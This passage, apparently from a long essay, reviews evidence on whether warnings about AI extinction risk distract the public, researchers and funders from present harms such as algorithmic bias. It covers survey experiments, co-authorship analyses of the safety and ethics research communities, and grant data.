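Participants read five headlines and answered questions straight afterwards. People who have followed the news for years have seen far more coverage, and its effects could build up. By 2024 many participants had probably already seen warnings about extinction, which had been in the news since the pause letter. If such warnings do crowd out other concerns, they may have partly done so before the experiments began, so five more headlines would have had less effect.

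The participants came from Prolific, a website where people take surveys for pay. Although Hoes and Gilardi balanced the samples by ideology and gender, people who take online surveys may know more about AI than most. Random assignment makes the comparison between groups fair, but the same headlines might affect other people differently, and all the participants were American or British.

A more basic problem is that the three main questions were about beliefs, not worry. People who think biased hiring is very likely have no reason to revise that estimate after reading about extinction, even if they now worry about extinction instead. The same problem affects the article's other main finding, that people are much more concerned about immediate risks. Participants rated immediate risks higher for capability and likelihood, but about the same for impact. Many safety researchers would also say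 that biased decisions, which already happen, are more likely within ten years than human extinction.

The pandemic research points to another difficulty. If worries compete for limited attention, a survey question about bias is a poor way to detect the competition, because the question makes people think about bias even if the headlines had distracted them from it. To test for limited attention, an experimenter could ask people after the headlines to name their biggest worry about AI in their own words, as O'Donovan and colleagues did in the UCL survey, or offer them a choice of articles to read next.

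Across the three studies, Hoes and Gilardi also measured several outcomes closer to action, including whether people would sign a petition for responsible AI development and whether they supported policies on AI. But their argument about distraction relies on the measures of capability, likelihood and impact, and signing a general petition wouldn't show which harm a person wanted to prevent.

In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says that discussion of long-term risks "is not automatically occurring at the expense of" alertness to present ones. The qualifier "automatically" seems right. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly presents the experiments as evidence against a simple distraction effect on individuals, while leaving open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

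### Does concern about bias crowd out fear of extinction?

The distraction hypothesis is that attention to extinction risk distracts people from present harms. Safety researchers might worry about the reverse, that stories about biased software make people forget about losing control of AI. These are separate effects, so evidence against one is not evidence against the other.

Headlines about extinction might affect readers differently from headlines about immediate harms. Extinction headlines describe AI as extremely powerful, and a system able to wipe out humanity could presumably also take people's jobs. Headlines about immediate harms often describe AI making stupid mistakes, such as rejecting a qualified applicant because of her name. Some readers might conclude that such an error-prone technology is no threat to humanity, while others might conclude that companies can't control even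 the systems they have now.

Hoes and Gilardi's design could settle this, since one group read only about immediate harms and everyone in Study 3 rated existential risks. They plot each group's average ratings, but in the text they describe only the effects of the existential headlines. They do not state whether reading about bias raised or lowered ratings of existential risk, though it should be possible to check this with the public data.

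A much smaller experiment tested both directions. Friedrich, in *Are AI safety and AI ethics memetic rivals*, surveyed 82 students for a four-week project in an AI governance course that began in October 2023. Some answered questions about AI safety first and others about AI bias first, so the first topic was more on their minds when they reached the second.

Neither order reduced concern about the second topic. Friedrich measured how significant respondents thought the problem was, whether they supported policies to address it, and whether they supported funding research on it. The only significant effect was that people who had first answered questions about AI safety gave more support to policies against bias (β = 0.23). Friedrich concludes that the two concerns are allies in public communication.

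Only about 40 people answered in each order, so the study could have missed a small or moderate fall. The increase may also be due to chance. The study made six comparisons (three measures in two directions), and even if none of the effects were real, there would be about a one in four chance that at least one would look significant. Question order can also affect answers for reasons unrelated to worry. For example, someone who has just endorsed rules for one AI risk may feel inconsistent opposing rules for another.

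The students' concern about AI safety and their concern about bias correlated at 0.28. Because the sample was small, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.07 to 0.47, though it is probably positive. The larger public surveys don't report the correlation between worry about bias and worry about extinction. This result is the closest substitute, although the students may have taken "AI safety" to cover more than extinction.

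### Which messages move people to act

People who believe AI might cause extinction may not act on that belief. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested which warnings about AI would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. In October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans messages on six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst.

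This need not contradict Hoes and Gilardi, whose existential headlines did change people's minds, because Trippenbach and colleagues used a forced choice. In each of fifteen questions, respondents saw four of the eighteen messages and picked the most and the least compelling. One theme therefore had to come last, even if every message would have made people sign a petition.

The researchers also did not test whether hearing about one harm changed people's concern about another. A voter might find a message about jobs slightly more compelling than one about extinction, and still become more worried about both after reading them.

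The ranking also doesn't follow the division between ethics and safety concerns. Jobs and inequality are both ethics concerns, but jobs ranked first, while people often picked the inequality messages as least compelling. Weapons of mass destruction, classed here as a safety concern, did moderately well. Trippenbach and colleagues think the successful themes are the ones people can connect with their own lives. Adults aged 18 to 24 were a partial exception to the general result, ranking existential risk fourth of the six themes.

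To explain its poor performance, Trippenbach and colleagues cite research suggesting that people defend themselves against reminders of death by dismissing them, though they acknowledge having no direct experimental evidence of this for AI. Hoes and Gilardi's participants rated existential risk higher after the warnings, so they did not simply dismiss them. People may instead accept that the danger exists but see no use in a petition.

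Trippenbach and colleagues also used Google searches as a rough measure of public attention. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked in May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published a statement on the risk signed by many leading researchers and executives, but even then they were very low. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when the press reported on a teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot. If public attention is finite, warnings of extinction seem to have taken up very little of it. Search data don't measure the attention of journalists or politicians, though, which may matter more.

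The team wants to reduce catastrophic risk. They propose campaigning on jobs and children, hoping that the resulting laws, such as compulsory testing and independent audits, will also protect people from worse dangers. This strategy depends on concern about present harms not distracting people much from catastrophic risk. They admit that politicians might stop at age limits for chatbots, in which case the campaign would have done little to prevent extinction.

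### Individual opinions and advocacy coalitions

Arvind Narayanan, one of the two computer scientists behind the phrase "normal technology", responded to Hoes and Gilardi's article by writing, "I was wrong about the distraction argument". He added that he had changed his mind more than a year earlier, so the experiments were not the reason.

Narayanan distinguishes two versions of the argument. The first, which Hoes and Gilardi tested, is that talk of extinction changes individual opinions. The second is that it strengthens one advocacy coalition and weakens another, so that lawmakers neglect present harms even if the public cares about them as much as ever. Headline experiments can't test the second version, which is closer to what critics such as Timnit Gebru mean when they talk about money and power.

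Narayanan thinks the second version has turned out to be wrong too. He says the safety and ethics coalitions have often benefited from each other since President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, even though they have generally been unwilling to work together. His view carries some weight because he is conceding a point against his earlier position, but it is one observer's reading of about two years of politics. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* cites an opposing argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential agendas for governing AI can obscure harms that researchers have already documented. Both sides could accept every result from the headline experiments and still disagree, because a coalition can lose funding or influence even if no voter becomes less worried about bias.

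## Whether researchers work and publish in separate groups

Researchers' concerns are a poor guide to what they work on. In AI Impacts' survey, reported by Grace and colleagues, 70% of researchers wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority, but few researchers publish any. Roytburg and Miller searched 102,329 papers from twelve AI conferences and found that only about 3% were purely about safety.

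### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller studied papers from 2020 to 2025 at conferences that included large general ones such as NeurIPS, several on language research, and the ethics conferences FAccT and AIES. They drew up 114 safety keywords (such as "reward hacking" and "existential risk") and 102 ethics keywords (such as "algorithmic bias" and "deepfakes"). They then used a language model to screen the abstracts of papers that matched at least one keyword and discard those mainly about something else, which left 6,442 papers.

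The keywords also determined each paper's field. About 45% of the papers matched only safety keywords, 46% matched only ethics keywords, and the rest were mixed. Each author got a score based on all of their papers.

Roytburg and Miller then built a network linking authors who had written a paper together, leaving out anyone with only one paper. They measured homophily, the tendency to work with similar people, as the share of links that join two people in the same field. It was 83.1% among the remaining 4,564 authors. In a second network, which linked papers that shared an author, 71.2% of links joined papers in the same field.

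They also report that 73.5% of the links involving a safety author lead to another safety author. The equivalent figure for ethics is 68.2%. We can use these figures to calculate how many links fall within each field and between the two, and how many would fall within a field if authors kept the same number of links but chose partners at random.

| Links | Between authors | Between papers |
|---|---|---|
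| Both in safety | 47% | 25% |
| Both in ethics | 36% | 46% |
| One in each | 17% | 29% |
| Same field (homophily) | 83% | 71% |
| Same field if partners were random | 51% | 52% |

Two fields of similar size would show about 50% homophily even if nobody cared which field a colleague came from. The observed 83% is far higher.

### How much depends on the labels

The percentages in the table fit together almost exactly if every author belongs to either safety or ethics. But 51% of the authors in the network were mixed, meaning that their papers matched keywords from both lists. Roytburg and Miller apparently either assigned these 2,328 people to the nearer field or left them out. Either way, their claim that four in five collaborations are between authors "exclusively focused on either safety or ethics" is misleading.

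A bigger problem is that the papers that link two authors also help to decide which field each author belongs to. Suppose that nobody has any preference, and a coin toss decides whether each paper is about safety or ethics. Two colleagues write three papers each, one of them together. Each colleague ends up mainly in the joint paper's field unless both of their other papers fall in the opposite field, so the probability is 3/4. The chance that both end up in the same field is:

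(3/4)² + (1/4)² = 62.5%

Colleagues who write more papers together will have matching labels even more often, so the method itself produces some of the 83%. Roytburg and Miller's significance tests don't correct for this, because shuffling the labels at random also removes the link between authors' labels and their joint papers. A better test would label each author using only papers written without the co-author in question, which should be possible with the published data.

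The keywords are also broad. The safety list in Roytburg and Miller's appendix includes "explainability" and "testing", and the ethics list includes "copyright" and "AI governance". An author labelled "safety" may work on making medical software easier to explain and never think about extinction. When Roytburg and Miller checked the keywords against 225 papers they had sorted by hand, the false-positive rate was 41% for safety and 56% for ethics. The language model fixed much of this by removing irrelevant papers, but the keywords still determined the final labels.

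Other features of the method could make the fields look closer than they are. Random labelling errors would make any real separation look smaller. The analysis also leaves out preprints and company reports, where much safety research appears, and people who publish only there may have even less contact with ethics researchers.

### A few people connect almost everyone

Roytburg and Miller describe the connection between the fields as fragile. They looked at the shortest chains of co-authors that lead from a safety author to an ethics author. The best-connected 1% of authors, about 46 people, lie on 58.0% of these chains, and the top 5% lie on 88.1%. (Their abstract attributes a similar figure to 5% of *papers*, but the results are for authors.)

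But when they shuffled the labels at random, the figures were still 52.9% and 86.4%. A few prolific people connect the whole network, whatever their field. *What holds AI safety together?*, a preliminary analysis of 200 safety papers by social science PhD students, found that a small group of researchers with several affiliations plays the same role within safety. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 100 best-connected authors, though, homophily rose only from 83.1% to 85.8%, so most of the direct collaboration between fields doesn't depend on them.

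Safety and ethics researchers are also less far apart than the homophily figure suggests. A chain of at most five links connects 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% when the labels are assigned at random. But such chains connect only 15.0% of ethics–ethics pairs, so by this measure ethics researchers are slightly closer to safety researchers than to one another.

### How often papers discuss the other field

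Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh collected every paper from AIES and FAccT since 2018 and added 1,780 safety papers, including preprints from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. They then used a language model to score how much each paper engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two fields' ideas.

They classify 95.4% of the papers as "disengagement", which they describe as a deliberate refusal to engage. But a paper is put in this category if it just doesn't discuss the other field in any depth. Someone writing about fairer loan decisions has no particular reason to mention extinction. The 95.4% therefore mostly reflects specialisation, which is normal in science.

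Outright hostility was rare, with 32 papers rejecting the other field's approach (26 from ethics and 6 from safety). This supports Häggström's impression that the complaints come mainly from the ethics side, though people may be ruder on social media than in journals. Safety papers were also more likely to mention ethics (40%) than ethics papers were to mention safety (25%).

The scores are somewhat uncertain. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's ratings agreed only moderately with the model's at first. Agreement improved after they read the model's reasons and revised some of their judgements.

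### How people who share worries can work apart

Suppose 100 researchers rate their concern about AI bias and AI catastrophe from 0 to 10. Fifty give bias a 9 and catastrophe an 8, and the other fifty do the reverse. Each works only on the harm they rated higher, and only with people who made the same choice.

Everyone in this example is very worried about both harms, so the overlap is 100%. Homophily is also 100%, because nobody collaborates with the other group. The correlation between the two ratings is −1, even though each person's ratings differ by only one point. The co-authorship network would be the same if each researcher had rated the other harm at zero.

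A small difference in priorities can lead to a complete division of labour because changing fields is hard. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 AI safety and ethics researchers and interviewed 17 of them, mainly about why the field does so little research with human participants. Technical researchers, who include most people working on alignment, collaborated across disciplines significantly less than social scientists or governance researchers did.

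Several of the obstacles were unrelated to which harms people feared. One interviewee said a computational paper cost under $1,000, while another had to abandon a $300,000 study of people using AI. Some students had supervisors who discouraged work with human participants. A philosopher said it was hard to find experts in human-centred AI to work with. Another interviewee thought the two communities use different methods but have the same goals. The interviewees volunteered, and Bo and colleagues think they were probably more sympathetic than most to research with people.

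Bristow and colleagues also cite differences in training. AI ethics grew out of research on algorithmic fairness and the social study of technology, while the problems of AI safety go back to mid-twentieth-century control theory. The two groups therefore learned different standards of evidence and often had little contact.

Distrust then makes contact less appealing. Some ethics researchers suffered professionally for warning about algorithmic harms, often at companies that now invest in safety work or at least claim to. Some have accused the safety community of having roots in eugenics. Safety researchers resent that accusation and complain that critics dismiss their arguments with insults. The two sides could distrust each other even if they shared the same concerns, and Bristow and colleagues note that they support many of the same policies.

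Unlike the other causes, disagreement over the likelihood of uncontrollable AI separates people's concerns as well as their work, because someone who thinks it practically impossible has little reason to fear it. A person who finds the danger absurd may also doubt that anyone sincerely believes in it, which adds to the distrust. Roytburg and Miller conclude that the barriers are more social and institutional than intellectual, but co-authorship records can't show why other researchers didn't write together.

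### The committed minorities that general surveys miss

The two camps are most likely to exist among people who work full time on AI ethics or safety, but general surveys of AI researchers include few of these people. Outside the specialist conferences, only about 5% of the papers that Roytburg and Miller searched were about ethics or safety.

Suppose that 95% of a survey's respondents are ordinary AI researchers, among whom worry about bias and worry about catastrophe correlate at 0.40. Another 2.5% are ethics specialists, who score 1.5 standard deviations above the average on worry about bias and 1.5 below it on worry about catastrophe. The last 2.5% are safety specialists with the opposite scores. The correlation in the whole survey is still about +0.25, which a reader would reasonably take as evidence against two camps, even though the specialists are completely divided.

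In Field's survey, the small group of safety researchers had little effect on the overall average, although their answers differed greatly from those of other academics. Their agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated averaged 1.57 out of 5, compared with 3.27 for other academics. The average for the whole sample was 3.13, and it would have been about 3.3 without the safety researchers.

The obvious remedy is to recruit from both communities and ask each about the other's issues. Saeri and colleagues' panel included many specialists from both, but its published averages combine the two groups. Bo and colleagues come closer. They recruited mainly through the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which attracts both communities. Every participant rated the risk of four scenarios, including biased decisions in courts, medicine and hiring, and a misaligned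 AI that leads to humanity losing control or going extinct.

Participants rated these two scenarios as riskier than the other two, which concerned programmers losing skills and the decline of less common languages. Risk ratings did not differ significantly between disciplines (p = 0.17). That test combined all four scenarios, so opposite differences on bias and extinction could have cancelled out, but Bo and colleagues also found no significant difference in risk ratings for any single scenario.

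This is some of the best evidence against a split in concern among specialists, but it is limited. The survey had 32 technical researchers and 26 social scientists, too few to detect a gap of half a point reliably. "Technical" covers people who evaluate models or study how they work, as well as safety researchers. People who attend a conference on both safety and ethics are probably friendlier to the other side than those who stay away. Bo and colleagues do not report the correlation between individuals' ratings of bias and extinction.

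### Did the warnings about extinction divert money and attention?

Separate communities can still compete for resources. Such competition is closer to Narayanan's coalition version of the distraction argument, which headline experiments can't test. Some evidence comes from what happened to ethics work after the warnings of spring 2023.

Policymakers continued to address present harms. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and job displacement. Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, had warned that month that talk of hypothetical harms diverts resources and legislators' attention, but she called the order "quite comprehensive". Britain's AI Safety Summit in November gives more support to the critics' concern. Three of its four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk, and the other covered democracy, civil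 rights and fairness. The British government said that existing national and international processes were better suited to addressing present harms.

Public interest in AI ethics did not collapse either. Google searches for "algorithmic bias" and "AI ethics" increased after the spring, and prominent critics such as Emily Bender, a co-author of "Stochastic Parrots", gained Twitter followers faster than before. But ChatGPT had made people more interested in AI generally, which could hide a distraction effect. A statistical analysis that tried to separate the distraction effect from this general interest found that interest in existential risk had no clear effect on interest in most ethics topics, though it slightly reduced searches for "AI ethics", and increased searches for the Algorithmic Justice League. The analysis relied on the unlikely assumption that nothing else affected both kinds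 of search.

Some of the main ethics organisations also received more money.

| Ford Foundation grants | 2021 | August 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic Justice League | $0.57 million over 5 years | $1.33 million over 3 years |
| DAIR | $1.00 million over 3 years | $1.10 million over 2 years |

In November 2023, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms. But grants take months to arrange, so a change in donors' priorities might not have shown up yet. The increases also can't show how much these organisations would have received if nobody had been talking about extinction.

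Häggström reviews this evidence and thinks it points to a substantial net gain for AI ethics in 2023, but he says too many other things were changing to draw strong conclusions about the cause. The person who collected the evidence works in AI governance, closer to the safety side, and considers each piece weak on its own.

Häggström also explains why attention to safety could help ethics. If it makes people take AI's effects on society more seriously in general, ethics may get more attention even if its share falls. Roytburg and Miller counted 938 papers on the two subjects in 2022 and 1,871 in 2024. If the share about ethics had fallen from 50% to 40%, the number of ethics papers would still have risen from 469 to 748.

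Later evidence is mostly anecdotal. One of Bo and colleagues' interviewees said of the 2026 conference that "the safety groups have money and presence", while another, who reviews grant applications, saw funders becoming more open to social research. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh list the influence of funding among the open questions. Comparing both fields' budgets over several years would be a good start.
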